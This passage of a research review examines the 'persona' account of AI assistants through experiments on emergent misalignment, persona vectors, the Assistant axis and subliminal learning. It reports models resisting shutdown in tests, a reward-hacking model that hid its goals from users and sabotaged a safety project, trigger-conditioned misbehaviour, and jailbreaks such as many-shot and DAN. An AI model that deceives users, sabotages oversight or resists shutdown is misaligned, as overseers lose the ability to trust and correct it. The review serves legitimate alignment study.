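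Another reader doubted that a model's eventual character is simply the one its developers described. Assistants say they wouldn't resist being shut down, yet some models have resisted in tests. The reader suggested testing whether a badly written character causes such problems by training a model to match the writings of a real person, such as Abraham Lincoln, whose character is presumably coherent. If a model with an invented character showed problems that the Lincoln model lacked, the likely cause would be that its developers had invented the character badly. The reader hadn't checked whether Lincoln wrote enough for this.

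Kind (2025), in *Humans Are Voids Too*, questioned the contrast with people, who also play several characters in one body, for example when they improvise on stage or change how they speak to suit their listeners. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, agreed with nearly everything in the essay except the suggestion that discussing future misalignment has much effect on how models turn out.

### The persona selection model

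Anthropic's version, from February 2026, treats post-training as a choice among characters the network can already write. Marks and colleagues set it out roughly as follows:

1. Predictive training teaches the network a distribution over personas, including many ideas of what the Assistant might be like.
2. Post-training shifts the distribution. Each training example counts as evidence, so personas that would have given the rewarded answer become more probable.
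3. The result is still a distribution, and the conversation so far can shift it again.
4. The Assistant's traits largely determine how the product behaves, so a good way to predict its behaviour is to ask what the Assistant would do.

The second step is the calculation in the table of helpers and saboteurs. The third step explains a known jailbreak in which a user fills the prompt with dozens of examples of an assistant obeying harmful requests. The examples are overwhelming evidence that this assistant obeys everything.

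The main recommendation for developers is to judge a training answer by what sort of person would give it, as well as by whether it is the answer they want. A company that wants its chatbot to keep its instructions secret could train it to say that it has none, or that it can't disclose them. Both answers keep the secret, but only a liar would give the first, so training on it may make the Assistant more willing to lie about other things. Similarly, training an assistant to respond to abuse with unfailing eagerness may produce one that hides frustration.

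Marks and colleagues also want more good role models in the training data, since many of the AIs in fiction are murderous. Some of the traits they would like Claude to have, such as being comfortable with getting switched off, hardly appear in stories, so somebody has to write stories that include them. They recommend treating the Assistant as if it had moral status, whether or not it does, because the network may otherwise portray it as someone who resents mistreatment. They are more hopeful about inspecting models from the inside, because researchers know what to look for if dangerous behaviour comes from familiar traits such as ambition or paranoia.

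Much of this advice resembles nostalgebraist's. The Anthropic essay adds a more explicit account of how training changes a character, with support from experiments on fine-tuning and on networks' internal activity.

### Selected or newly built

Selection, taken literally, can't fully explain post-training. No character in the original training data knew how to use Anthropic's format for calling software tools, and a prior probability of zero stays zero whatever the evidence. Marks and colleagues accept that post-training teaches new abilities, and say that in this case the network learns that the Assistant knows the format. That is a reasonable extension, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because one could describe almost any new behaviour as something the Assistant has learned.

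They give several reasons to expect post-training to reuse personas. A network that can write characters with many different goals already has flexible machinery for goal-directed behaviour. Developers mostly reward responses that a helpful person might give. Training also seems to adapt existing machinery more readily than it builds new machinery, much as evolution turned one kind of forelimb into wings, flippers and arms.

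Reinforcement learning can, however, produce goal-directed behaviour without personas. Programs that learned chess and Go from scratch had no human characters to draw on. Marks and colleagues therefore consider a range of possibilities. At one end, the network has no goals of its own and is like an operating system on which the Assistant runs. At the other, the network is an alien creature wearing the Assistant as a mask. People in the field draw this creature as a shoggoth, a tentacled monster from H. P. Lovecraft's fiction.

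An intermediate case is the most instructive. Suppose a network can write Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Its developers train it to answer questions well but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It might learn to write an Alice who lies, or it might write Alice most of the time and switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case, Bob truthfully says he doesn't know, so the product deceives its users even though neither character lies. Someone who studied only the characters' honesty would miss this deception. The distinction between network and character matters here because the network has the information, unlike in the World Cup example.

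One reader suggested that heavy reinforcement learning could instead gradually distort the Assistant itself, with no separate creature behind the mask. After enough training, the character would no longer resemble anyone in the original data, and it could no longer be distinguished from the network. This seems at least as plausible as the shoggoth, and it would weaken the case for reasoning about the Assistant as if it were a person.

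Marks and colleagues leave the matter open. They expect that much more post-training would give other kinds of agency more chance to develop. They had not noticed their model becoming a worse guide during 2025, when post-training grew substantially, but they describe this as an intuitive impression. A 2026 piece by nostalgebraist, listed in Gwern's *'AI mode collapse' directory*, has a less reassuring title, "LLM Assistant Personas Seem Increasingly Incoherent (Some Subjective Observations)".

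### The debt to earlier writing

Marks and colleagues "claim no originality for the ideas presented here" and name Andreas, janus, Hubinger, Shanahan, Byrnes and nostalgebraist among those who had discussed them before. This is strong evidence that the informal writing reached a leading AI company, but weaker evidence that the persona idea came from long use of GPT-3. Although janus and nostalgebraist had both used GPT-3 at length, Andreas argued from the training data and published experiments.

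Some readers thought the debt was larger than the list suggests. One called the essay a good summary of what people around janus had believed about two years earlier, but said it fit models with extensive character training less well. Another disagreed and pointed to the essay's new experiments. A third said that catching up with that group's thinking mostly required talking to its members in person. If so, the published record probably understates what heavy users contributed, and outsiders cannot check by how much.

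Anthropic's researchers appeal several times in their essay to their own experience of Claude, which they found "shockingly human-like". But one of the three wrote in the discussion that they had been sceptical of thinking in terms of personas until an experiment in which a model trained to write insecure code began to express a wish to harm people.

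## Experiments that tested the persona idea

The insecure-code experiment that changed that researcher's mind grew out of a study of whether a model can describe habits it has picked up through fine-tuning, which is further training on a small, specialised dataset. Owain Evans, the last-named author of the paper on the experiment, explained this on the AI safety podcast AXRP (2025). Quanta Magazine (2025) reported that one model, trained on examples of risky choices, described its approach to decisions as "bold" and "risk-seeking". The group trained another model to write code with security holes. It could describe this habit too, but when the researchers asked it to rate its own alignment from 0 to 100, it gave a surprisingly low number.

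Jan Betley, the paper's first author, wondered whether the model really was misaligned, so he asked it open-ended questions unrelated to code, such as which historical figures it would invite to dinner. Some of the answers listed leading Nazis. Evans suspected at first that the fine-tuning had simply broken the model.

The group therefore discovered the effect by informally questioning a model they had trained themselves. The original GPT-4o gave almost no such answers in thousands of samples, so talking to the released model would not have revealed it.

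### Insecure code and its controls

Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that contained an undisclosed security hole. They then asked the model questions unrelated to code. About 6 per cent of its answers were misaligned on questions they had chosen in advance, and about 20 per cent on a smaller set they had picked because it brought out the effect. They called this emergent misalignment. They also fine-tuned GPT-4o on other datasets to find out which feature of the data caused the misalignment.

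| Fine-tuning data | Behaviour on unrelated questions |
|---|---|
| Insecure code that the user didn't ask for | Misaligned in 6 or 20 per cent of answers |
| Secure code in reply to nearly the same requests | Misaligned in 1 or 2 per cent at most |
| Insecure code that the user wants for a computer security class | Misalignment mostly gone |
| Compliance with harmful requests | Rarely misaligned, though willing to help with harmful requests |
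| Insecure code after a trigger phrase, secure code otherwise | Misaligned only when the trigger is present |

The security-class control is the most informative because it keeps the code insecure and changes only the reason for writing it. Evans's explanation is that the original examples make a malicious Assistant more probable, while the security-class examples don't.

The calculation works as it did for the helper and the flatterer. Suppose, to invent some figures, that a malicious assistant hides a hole in half of its programs and a helpful one leaves a hole by accident in one program out of fifty. Each insecure example then multiplies the odds of malice by 25. If the odds start at one in a million, after $n$ examples they are

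$$\frac{P(\text{malicious})}{P(\text{helpful})} = 10^{-6}\times 25^{\,n}$$

which is nearly ten to one after only five examples. If the user has asked for the hole, both assistants would supply it, and the odds don't move.

The examples fit equally well with an assistant who is malicious only about Python. In a later 80,000 Hours interview, *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, Evans suggested that the network learns general malice because hardly anyone in its original training data is vicious about code and kind about everything else.

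Taken literally, the calculation predicts that after 6,000 examples the model should be malicious practically all the time, yet even on the selected questions it gave normal answers four times out of five. Evans replied that training stops changing the model once it reliably writes insecure code, and that coding requests look so unlike ordinary chat that the model can keep its old persona outside them. The group's one attempt at training for longer hardly raised the misalignment, which fits the first reply. Both replies are sensible, but they describe how networks learn and don't follow from the persona idea alone.

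The persona idea did not predict the result either, although people had been writing about simulated characters for more than two years. Evans knew of no theoretical argument that had anticipated it, and the people in a small survey his group ran did not expect it. Persona theory explained it afterwards, and the explanation fit some later findings. For example, *Emergent Misalignment* (Evans, 2025) reports that the effect was stronger in GPT-4.1, a newer model, and also appeared in models that had not yet been trained on human preferences.

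The security-class control data can also produce misalignment. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-4.1 trained on this data showed substantial misalignment when the test questions stated that the task was for educational purposes. Mixing insecure code with ordinary helpful chat produced the same pattern. With up to 90 per cent insecure code in the mixture, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4 per cent of the time. When a system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation) told the model to format its answer as a Python string, the rate was 22.3 per cent for a mixture with 20 per cent insecure code and 25.0 per cent for one with 90 per cent.

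In another dataset, recipes contained a poisonous ingredient only if they also contained fish or seafood. After training on a mixture with 20 per cent poisoned recipes, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to "Hey I feel bored on a road trip", but 8.7 per cent of its answers to the same remark about a fishing trip were misaligned. When asked how to make money quickly in the maritime industry, such a model might suggest stealing cargo. No one in the training data is malicious only in matters related to the sea, so the network evidently can learn an improbable character when the examples fit one. But within that topic, the misalignment still spread from recipes to theft, as one would expect from the persona account.

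### Tests designed around personas

Evans's group used the persona explanation to design an experiment. If training selects a character, harmless facts that identify a bad person should be enough to produce that character, even with no bad behaviour in the data. The group fine-tuned a model on about 90 answers that Hitler might have given to innocuous questions, such as that he liked Wagner's music. The answers identify Hitler only when taken together. The model then gave its name as Adolf Hitler and expressed his views on politics, which the group had carefully left out of the training data.

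In this experiment, the persona idea came before the result. Evans told 80,000 Hours that the researchers adjusted the set-up until it worked, so the experiment shows that this can happen, but not how often it would. A user who listed the same ninety facts in a prompt would probably get a similar character, but that wouldn't show that training on them has the same effect.

A related finding was also accidental. A model trained to use 19th-century bird names that have since gone out of use began to answer as if it were still the 19th century, and named the electric telegraph as a recent invention. This didn't happen with every model, and the group doesn't know why.

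*Story Imprinting* (2026) is a sharper test because it compares characters within the same data. It trained models on stories in which a helpful character and a less helpful one each had a distinctive habit. The Assistant picked up the helpful character's habit more strongly in every setting, whereas it should have picked up both equally if training on stories merely made both habits more common. When a system prompt made the model sarcastic, the preference reversed in favor of the sarcastic character's habit. These results are what one would expect if the network treats a story as evidence about whoever resembles the character in it.

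Marks and colleagues cite a related result from Tice and colleagues (2026), who found that adding descriptions of badly behaved AIs to a model's original training data made the resulting assistant behave worse. Descriptions of well-behaved AIs had the opposite effect. All of these comparisons require control over the model's training data, so researchers can't make them with a released model alone.

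### Features for villains and jokers

As a network processes each token, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. Researchers can look for directions in these numbers that correspond to recognisable concepts. They can do this with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite each list as a sum of a few entries, called features, from a very large dictionary.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, used this tool at OpenAI to find what fine-tuning had changed. They first showed that the effect extends beyond code. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions on each of eight other subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, with correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on the wrong answers produced misalignment for every subject, while fine-tuning on the correct ones did not.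 Subtly wrong answers produced slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones.

They then searched for the features responsible:

1. They compared the average activity of 2.1 million features on 44 test questions before and after fine-tuning, and kept the 1,000 that had risen most.
2. They added each of these to the original GPT-4o's activations, a technique called steering, to see whether the model became misaligned.
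3. They subtracted the effective ones from the misaligned models, to see whether the misalignment went away.
4. They looked up the texts on which the ten strongest features were most active.

The strongest of the ten features was most active on quotations from morally dubious characters, so they named it the "toxic persona" feature. Its rise in activity separated every misaligned model in the study from every aligned one. Several of the others responded to sarcasm, satire or fan fiction. AXRP's interviewer had noticed a similar tone just by reading the answers that Betley's group published, which struck him as "campy". Evans warned him that the group had picked those answers partly because they were amusing, but the features suggest the impression was right.

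OpenAI's team also used reinforcement learning on o3-mini, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. The training signal was only a score that rewarded wrong answers, so the model had no malicious text to copy, but it still became misaligned. Its reasoning sometimes referred to a "bad boy persona" or to DAN, the character from the old ChatGPT jailbreaks. Anyone with access to the reasoning could have seen this without a sparse autoencoder, but only after OpenAI had trained the model.

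The persona idea passed this test, which it could have failed if the features had related to programming or to nothing recognisable. The test was not very severe, because the team trained its sparse autoencoder on the kind of text GPT-4o had originally learned from, and an autoencoder trained that way is bad at finding anything that fine-tuning creates from scratch. Marks and colleagues raise the same worry about interpretability research in general, comparing it to searching only under the streetlight. The fine-tuned models' pattern of misbehaviour also didn't match the effect of any single feature, so a mixture of characters describes them better than a single villain.

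In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the feature search on four models with public parameters. Steering with a single feature made aligned models misbehave in up to 62 per cent of answers. They searched a million web documents for the source of these features and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination.

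In OpenAI's most hopeful result, 35 steps of training on secure code nearly eliminated the misalignment, and the same amount of training on correct health advice left only 0.5 per cent. But OpenAI measured this on the standard questions. Dubiński and colleagues trained their insecure-code models on up to 10,000 examples of good behaviour, far more than OpenAI used, and the misalignment still came back when the prompt looked like code. OpenAI's own measurements hint at this too, because the toxic persona feature rose noticeably when only 5 per cent of the training data was bad, although the models still scored zero for misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues found misalignment at the same proportion by asking for answers as Python strings. The two groups used different mixtures, so the match may be partly luck, but the feature seems to have been detecting something that the standard questions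 missed.

### Trait vectors and the Assistant axis

Anthropic's work on persona vectors, by Chen and colleagues (2025), uses a simpler method. It starts from a description of a trait in ordinary words, such as "evil". The model answers a set of questions under prompts that call for the trait and again under prompts that call for its opposite. The persona vector, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, is the difference between the average activations in the two cases:

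$$v = \bar h_{\text{trait}} - \bar h_{\text{opposite}}$$

Adding a multiple of $v$ to the activations strengthens the trait, and subtracting it weakens it. Chen and colleagues tried this with evil, flattery and a tendency to make things up. They found that the same vectors tracked changes of character caused by either prompts or fine-tuning. Marks and colleagues count this as evidence for their view that fine-tuning works like added evidence about who is speaking.

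A later audit, *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026), found that fine-tuning on data that displayed a trait raised its frequency from between 4 and 34 per cent to between 89 and 100 per cent. Subtracting the vector from the original models while they answered usually pushed the trait below 6 per cent, but on one Llama model, suppressing invented facts left only 40 per cent of the answers coherent. Chen and colleagues' other technique, preventative steering, adds the vector during fine-tuning to reduce the pressure on the network to learn the trait. It suppressed the trait only partly. Steering one trait also affected how readily models refused harmful requests, usually but not always for the better. The audit ran each condition once.

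Despite its name, a persona vector represents a trait, not a person. Chen and colleagues' results can therefore be explained without the persona idea, by treating a model as a machine with a set of adjustable tendencies. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) casts doubt even on that explanation, because the standard method couldn't extract a vector for some traits. The origin of the vectors gives persona theory more support. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) followed four of them, including evil and humour, and found that they form during predictive training and remain usable after post-training.

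In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for whole characters by having Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B each play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost. The models answered 240 questions in each role under five different prompts. The researchers averaged the activations for each role and calculated the directions along which these averages differed most. In all three models, the main direction ran from fantastical characters at one end to evaluators and consultants at the other, and the default Assistant was almost at the consultants' end. The researchers defined the Assistant axis as the difference between the Assistant's average activations and the average over all the roles.

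To find out whether post-training had created this axis, they added it to the activations of two base models and had them complete sentences such as "My job is to". The completions described more therapists and consultants and fewer people with a religious calling. This is good evidence that post-training built on characters that were already there, and persona theory had predicted as much. (A second check is weaker. The main directions in Gemma's base model were nearly identical, but the researchers had calculated them from text that the post-trained model wrote.)

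The study also measured a drift that heavy users had long described, in which a chatbot turns into somebody else during a long conversation. Lu and colleagues had other AI models play the users in 100 conversations on each of four subjects. The three models stayed close to the Assistant when the subject was coding or writing, and moved away from it in therapy-like conversations and in discussions of AI self-awareness. Reading long transcripts had already revealed this drift, but it could hardly have shown that the user's latest message accounted for between 53 and 77 per cent of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, or that the message was a poor predictor of how far that reply had moved from the previous one. These findings count somewhat against Nardo's picture of a villain who takes over and never leaves. However, a reply can be far from the Assistant without being villainous,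 and the simulated users' messages depended on the earlier conversation.

To limit the drift, the researchers prevented activations from moving too far from the Assistant:

$$h \leftarrow h - v\cdot\min(\langle h,v\rangle-\tau,\;0)$$

Here $\langle h,v\rangle$ measures how far the activations $h$ lie along the axis $v$ (taken to have length one), and $\tau$ is the lowest value allowed. If $\tau$ is 5, the formula adds three units of $v$ to activations that measure 2 and leaves those that measure 7 unchanged. Applying it to Qwen and Llama cut harmful answers to role-playing jailbreaks by nearly 60 per cent without lowering scores on four tests of ability. After such a cut, a model that gave harmful answers to 65 per cent of these jailbreaks, the lowest rate among the three models, would still give them to about 26 per cent.

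Position on the axis is at best a rough predictor of harm. Its correlation with the rate of harmful answers was between 0.39 and 0.52, so it accounts for 15 to 27 per cent of the variation. Angel and demon personas are about equally far from the Assistant, but the demons gave more harmful answers.

### Models that learned to cheat

One objection to all the fine-tuning experiments is that no company would deliberately train a chatbot on six thousand security holes. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) therefore tried to get the same effect from something close to the company's normal post-training. They gave a Claude model automatically scored programming tasks, and in some of them the model could get a high score without doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking.

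According to Evans's account in 80,000 Hours, as the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in ways unrelated to the tasks. When a user asked about its goals, it wrote in its reasoning that it really wanted reward and that people wouldn't like this, then told the user that it wanted to be helpful. When the researchers had it work on real code for a safety project, it tried to sabotage the project.

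The researchers then used a method called inoculation prompting, changing the instructions during training to say that cheating was allowed on these tasks. The model still learned to cheat, but most of the other misbehaviour did not appear. Marks and colleagues compare this to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches acting rather than bullying. Persona theory was more useful here than in the original discovery because it indicates which change to the instructions should matter, although Betley's security-class control had already suggested the same change. Showing this effect required two training runs that rewarded the same cheating under different instructions, so no one could have found it by talking to a released model.

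Wang and colleagues got a different result in OpenAI's version of the experiment. A model trained to cheat on coding problems became more deceptive and more inclined to sabotage oversight, but scored zero on their main test of misalignment. They counted only malicious, illegal or unethical answers as misaligned, so part of the disagreement is about how to define misalignment.

*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reproduced the main finding. Misalignment rose at about the point in training where cheating began, runs that never learned to cheat showed no such rise, and inoculation prompts reduced misalignment in cheating models to about the level of those runs. The researchers then tried to get the same protection by training a model, before the coding tasks, on invented documents meant to teach it that cheating is compatible with good behaviour. The model stated this belief when questioned and defended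 it in debate, but the belief didn't prevent the misalignment.

This is awkward for the persona selection model. Marks and colleagues argue that documents about the Assistant and examples of its behaviour both count as evidence about its character. So if the network has learned that a good assistant may cheat, cheating should no longer suggest a bad one. They could reply that the belief was too superficial to affect how the network interprets its training, as the study's title implies. But then it would help to have a way to tell deep beliefs from shallow ones before seeing the result.

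Inoculation prompts have a related problem. In Dubiński and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments, a prompt that resembled the inoculation prompt could bring the misalignment back, even if it meant the opposite. If the network had inferred a character from what the instructions meant, a prompt with the opposite meaning should not have had this effect. The effect was smaller when the training examples came from the model itself or included its reasoning, both of which are closer to Anthropic's procedure.

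### Rival explanations

*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) suggests that there may be less to explain. It also got misalignment from narrow fine-tuning, but found that the effect depended heavily on apparently trivial properties of the data. A few good examples seemed to cure the models almost at once, but the good and bad examples differed in length. When the researchers matched the lengths, the quick cure disappeared, and the models could switch between good and bad behaviour repeatedly. The study found little evidence of a stable internal sign of misalignment. These results cast doubt on measurements of how permanent the effect is, but they don't explain why training on the same insecure code causes less misalignment when the user in the examples has asked for it.

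*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) casts doubt on whether persona explanations will generalise, because they rest on features and vectors that researchers extracted from particular datasets. It instead examines whether the base model already represents the narrow training examples and the broad misbehaviour as similar. If so, training on the examples could produce the misbehaviour without a persona. This isn't obviously a different theory, since a base model might represent insecure code and praise for dictators as similar because the same sort of person produces both.

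A third possibility is that fine-tuning damages the network's ability to tell characters apart, so the Assistant picks up traits from other characters. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes distinguishing this from selection by fine-tuning a model on harmful data while also training it to keep its other characters distinct. If the Assistant still turned bad, collapse could not be the whole explanation.

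Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B on six kinds of bad data and compared the models' behavior with their self-descriptions. Some behaved harmfully and described themselves as misaligned, like the model that first caught Betley's attention. Others behaved just as harmfully but identified as aligned. Self-descriptions can't be used to test the persona idea if both results count as confirmation, with the first kind of model explained as an honest villain and the second as a hypocrite, a common character in fiction.

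*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) intervened on the network instead of only measuring it. Earlier attempts to penalise the relevant features during training had failed because the network learned to represent the same trait in other ways. This study removed a whole set of directions associated with personas, and the misalignment did not return when training continued for a second pass through the data. This strengthens the case that these directions are a cause of the misalignment and not just a symptom.

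The hardest result to explain in terms of characters is subliminal learning, also from Evans's group. They gave one model a preference for owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed any numbers that might be connected to owls and trained a second model on the rest. The second model then preferred owls about 60 per cent of the time, but only if both models came from the same base model. A fondness for owls doesn't change which numbers a person would write, and if the numbers contained some hint of the author's character, a second model from a different base model should have picked it up too. The Assistant can therefore acquire a trait without the model inferring what sort of character would write the training data, which people would not have predicted by thinking of the model as a person.

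### Whether anything besides the persona drives behaviour

Subliminal learning concerns how a model acquires a trait. Whether the Assistant's traits account for everything a chatbot does is a separate question, and nobody has yet measured this. The closest figure comes from Lu and colleagues, who found that the directions separating their roles account for 19 to 34 per cent of the variation in activations during ordinary chats. They think the rest probably relates to the content and grammar of the replies. This figure isn't a share of behaviour, since a very small difference in activations could decide whether a model sends a blackmail letter.

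Marks and colleagues discuss several kinds of behaviour that don't look like any persona. Models have written that 9.11 is greater than 9.9, and strings of near-gibberish can make them comply with requests they would otherwise refuse. Marks and colleagues attribute such cases to the network's limited ability to write the character, much as a novelist who is bad at physics will write an unconvincing physicist. This explanation is plausible for the arithmetic error, but if applied freely, it could be used to explain away any failure of the theory, because any strange reply could be attributed to bad writing.

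Researchers also looked at what post-trained models write outside a conversation. When Claude Opus 4.6 received a bare request for a poem about cats, with no chat formatting, it continued the text as if the request were part of a data file, as a base model might. An agent with its own goals behind the persona could have revealed itself there, and there was no sign of one. But this result doesn't rule out an agent that acts only when something is at stake.

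In a more puzzling experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was given a user's message to continue. The message promised it a pleasant task if a coin came up heads and a harmful one if it came up tails, and broke off just before the result. Claude continued with "heads" 88 per cent of the time and "tails" 1 per cent. Across fifty versions of the prompt, which varied the tasks and the side of the coin assigned to each, Claude consistently favoured the result that led to the task it preferred. Its base model gave both results about equal probability. An ordinary chat window wouldn't allow this test, because users can't have the model finish their messages.

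The Assistant isn't speaking in that sentence, so its preferences shouldn't affect how a fair coin lands. Perhaps post-training changed the network's expectations about how conversations go, and it is still only predicting text. Or the network may have acquired a slight tendency to push events in the Assistant's favour, which would be a drive outside the character even if it serves the character's tastes. Marks and colleagues don't think their observations strongly favour either explanation. One could repeat the test on one of the public models while steering it away from the Assistant. If the bias disappeared, it would probably depend on the persona, but if it stayed, the case for a separate drive in the network would be stronger.

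## Practical familiarity as a kind of knowledge

Most of the experiments on the persona idea required control over a model's training or access to its activations. Someone who has spent several hundred hours only typing prompts has neither, but presumably knows something a newcomer doesn't. Judging the general claim requires saying what that knowledge is.

### What long use teaches

A user who has spent months running the opening of the keeper's log through a base model will have expectations about the next run. They might expect that three or four of twenty continuations will be any good, that one will repeat the opening sentence, and that the keeper is far more likely to hear voices than to cook lunch. These expectations can be wrong, so the user can test them.

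Skill in eliciting behaviour is different from skill in predicting it. A user may foresee that a prompt will fail without knowing what to write instead. A user skilled at eliciting behaviour who wants thorough explanations might write a scene between a teacher and a student, and would have a good guess about what to change if the scene didn't work.

Long use may also teach people that some questions about language models are badly posed. A user who has seen GPT-3 generate praise for science in one character's voice and mockery of it in another's will respond to "Does GPT-3 approve of science?" by asking which character the question is about. Recognizing such questions is the part of practical familiarity closest to conceptual work. It is also the hardest part to test, because there is no agreed standard for whether a question makes sense.

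Practical familiarity differs from knowing published results. A person can know that step-by-step reasoning raises mathematics scores without having watched a model work through a problem, and so have no sense of where it is likely to make mistakes. Practical familiarity also differs from knowing how a model works. Trott (2023), in *In cautious defense of LLM-ology*, separates "behaviourist" study of a model's outputs from "internalist" study of its activations. Anyone with a model's parameters can calculate exactly how it will complete "I like my coffee with cream and", but Trott points out that they may not be able to tell from the parameters alone how it responds to a whole class of sentences. A heavy user may have a fair idea of how the model responds to that class without having access to its parameters.

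Hours of use don't guarantee familiarity with a model, because what users learn depends on what they try. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Evans describes "helpful-only" models at Anthropic, which answer every request, including harmful ones, so that staff can measure what dangerous things a model could do. These models turned out to be somewhat misaligned. The people working with them hadn't realised this, presumably because they had been giving the models tasks and had seldom asked about the models' own attitudes.

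### Whether the knowledge is tacit

We know some things that we cannot put into words. In *Tacit Knowing*, Polanyi (1962) gives the example of a person who knows how to ride a bicycle but cannot say how they keep their balance. In Polanyi's account, we know the particulars of such knowledge only by relying on them while we attend to something else, and a particular loses its meaning if we focus wholly on it. A heavy user of language models who senses that a story is about to fall into a loop may likewise be relying on dozens of small features of the text that they cannot list. Nardo's diagnosis of a failed jailbreak, which Nardo found hard to explain, also looks like tacit knowledge.

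The best evidence on practical familiarity comes from a related skill, telling AI-written text from human writing. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks...*, tested this skill on 300 non-fiction articles in five batches of 60. Humans wrote half of them, and AI models given the same titles and subtitles wrote the other half. The readers got no training or feedback. Five of them often used language models for writing. Four others, who read only the first batch, used them for other things or not at all.

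| First batch | Five frequent users | Four others |
|---|---|---|
| AI articles they identified | 92.7% | 56.7% |
| Human articles they wrongly called AI | 3.3% | 52.5% |
| Average confidence, out of 5 | 4.39 | 4.03 |

Random guessing would give 50 per cent in each of the first two rows, so the other four did hardly better than chance, although they were almost as confident as the frequent users. Over all five batches, the frequent users' majority vote got one article in 300 wrong.

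Nine readers is a small sample. The researchers noticed the first of the five because of a nearly perfect score, but they then recruited four more people with similar backgrounds who did about as well, so the result isn't just luck. It is unclear how much of the skill came from using language models. The frequent users used them for editing, copywriting and creative writing, and people who do that work may already have been better readers of prose.

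Russell and colleagues then in effect tested Polanyi's idea. They paid each frequent user to write down the clues they looked for, compiled the clues into a guidebook, and told OpenAI's o1-pro to use it to write articles that would get past a reader who followed it. The users' majority vote still caught all thirty articles. They also had GPT-4o judge articles with the guidebook in its prompt. The best version caught 78 per cent of AI articles over the five batches, but only 3.3 per cent of those that o1-pro had disguised.

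This looks like a gap between what the readers knew and what they could put into words. However, o1-pro may have followed the guidebook badly, and the readers could name new clues when they read the disguised articles, such as too many people with titles like "Dr." or "Prof." Giving the guidebook to the four inexperienced readers would have been a better test, because it would have shown directly how much of the skill people can pass on in words.

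Part of what people learn from long use of a language model is therefore plausibly tacit knowledge, mainly their expectations of how it will behave and their skill in eliciting particular behavior. A finished concept can't be tacit, because if janus had only had a feeling for how GPT-3's characters come and go, nobody else could have used the idea, disputed it or checked it against the training penalty.

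### Whether one can learn it by talking

Interactional expertise is the ability to talk about a practical skill as an expert would without being able to practise it. According to *Interactional expertise as a third kind of knowledge*, people acquire it by spending time talking with practitioners. The standard example is the sociologist Harry Collins, who studied physicists searching for gravitational waves. American Scientist reports that he can discuss the subject well enough to pass for an expert, though he can't do the experiments or the mathematics. Collins developed the idea with Robert Evans, and in *Expertise revisited, Part I* (2015) they return to its origins to set out what is essential to it.

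It fits a theorist who rarely prompts a model but often talks to people who do. The reader who thought outsiders could catch up with janus's group mainly by talking to its members had this way of learning in mind. It fits a heavy user of GPT-3 less well, because that person practises the skill and learns it from the model's output rather than from other users.

If theorists can learn enough this way, the strong form of the general claim is false, because good conceptual work could draw on long experience of models without every theorist having that experience. Collins told Physics World that nobody in a big scientific collaboration can have every technical skill the project needs, and that science would be impossible without interactional expertise.

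Imitation games offer a way to test for this kind of knowledge. *Experiments with interactional expertise* describes games in which people who had spent long enough among specialists talked indistinguishably from them, while people without that background gave themselves away. A judge could question a heavy user and a well-connected theorist about base models in the same way. But the game tests how people talk, and talking like a heavy user doesn't imply being able to predict the next rollout. Collins, in *Are experts right or are they members of expert groups*, deliberately avoids defining expertise by whether the expert is right, but being right matters a good deal for the general claim.

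### The case for black-box investigators

In May 2022, four months before janus's essay on simulators, Buck Shlegeris of the alignment organisation Redwood Research argued that more people should study language models purely through their behaviour. In outline, the argument of Buck (2022), in *The case for becoming a black-box investigator of language models*, is this:

1. Researchers can learn about a language model from its behaviour alone, much as psychologists learn about people without examining their brains.
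2. Someone who works at this for months could become unusually good at it.
3. Alignment research has uses for the skill.
4. The work suits analytical people who love thinking about language but not mathematics or computer science, so more people could do it.

The suggested activities begin with spending a lot of time with models and writing with their help, to learn their quirks and what knowledge they contain. The investigator would also run small experiments on models of different sizes, such as checking whether they can complete "Grass is green, egg yolk is". Changing a text and watching how the predictions change can show where a model relies on a superficial cue. The last activity is to look for ordinary-seeming text that makes a model behave very strangely.

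Interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside a network, would benefit because they need behaviours worth explaining. Shlegeris was then working on the smallest version of GPT-2 and wanted to talk to someone who had played with it for a long time. Investigators could also help with prompts, build demonstrations in which a model shows a mild form of a dangerous tendency, and find inputs that lead models to misbehave so that developers can train against them. Shlegeris would not want to rely on this last use. One reader doubted that it would help with deception at all, since a deceptive model's behaviour looks fine.

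In 2022, the second premise was mostly a guess. The results on AI-written text now give it some support, at least for one narrow skill. But the argument gives only limited support to the general claim, because none of the benefits it lists is a new concept. They are services to other researchers, most of whom know machine learning, and a team could get all of them by including one experienced investigator. When a reader asked whether such a person should know some machine learning, Shlegeris answered that it was probably somewhat helpful but not very important. That opinion is about investigators and doesn't imply that the people who use their findings could do without such knowledge.

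### Prompting and interpretability as ways of finding things

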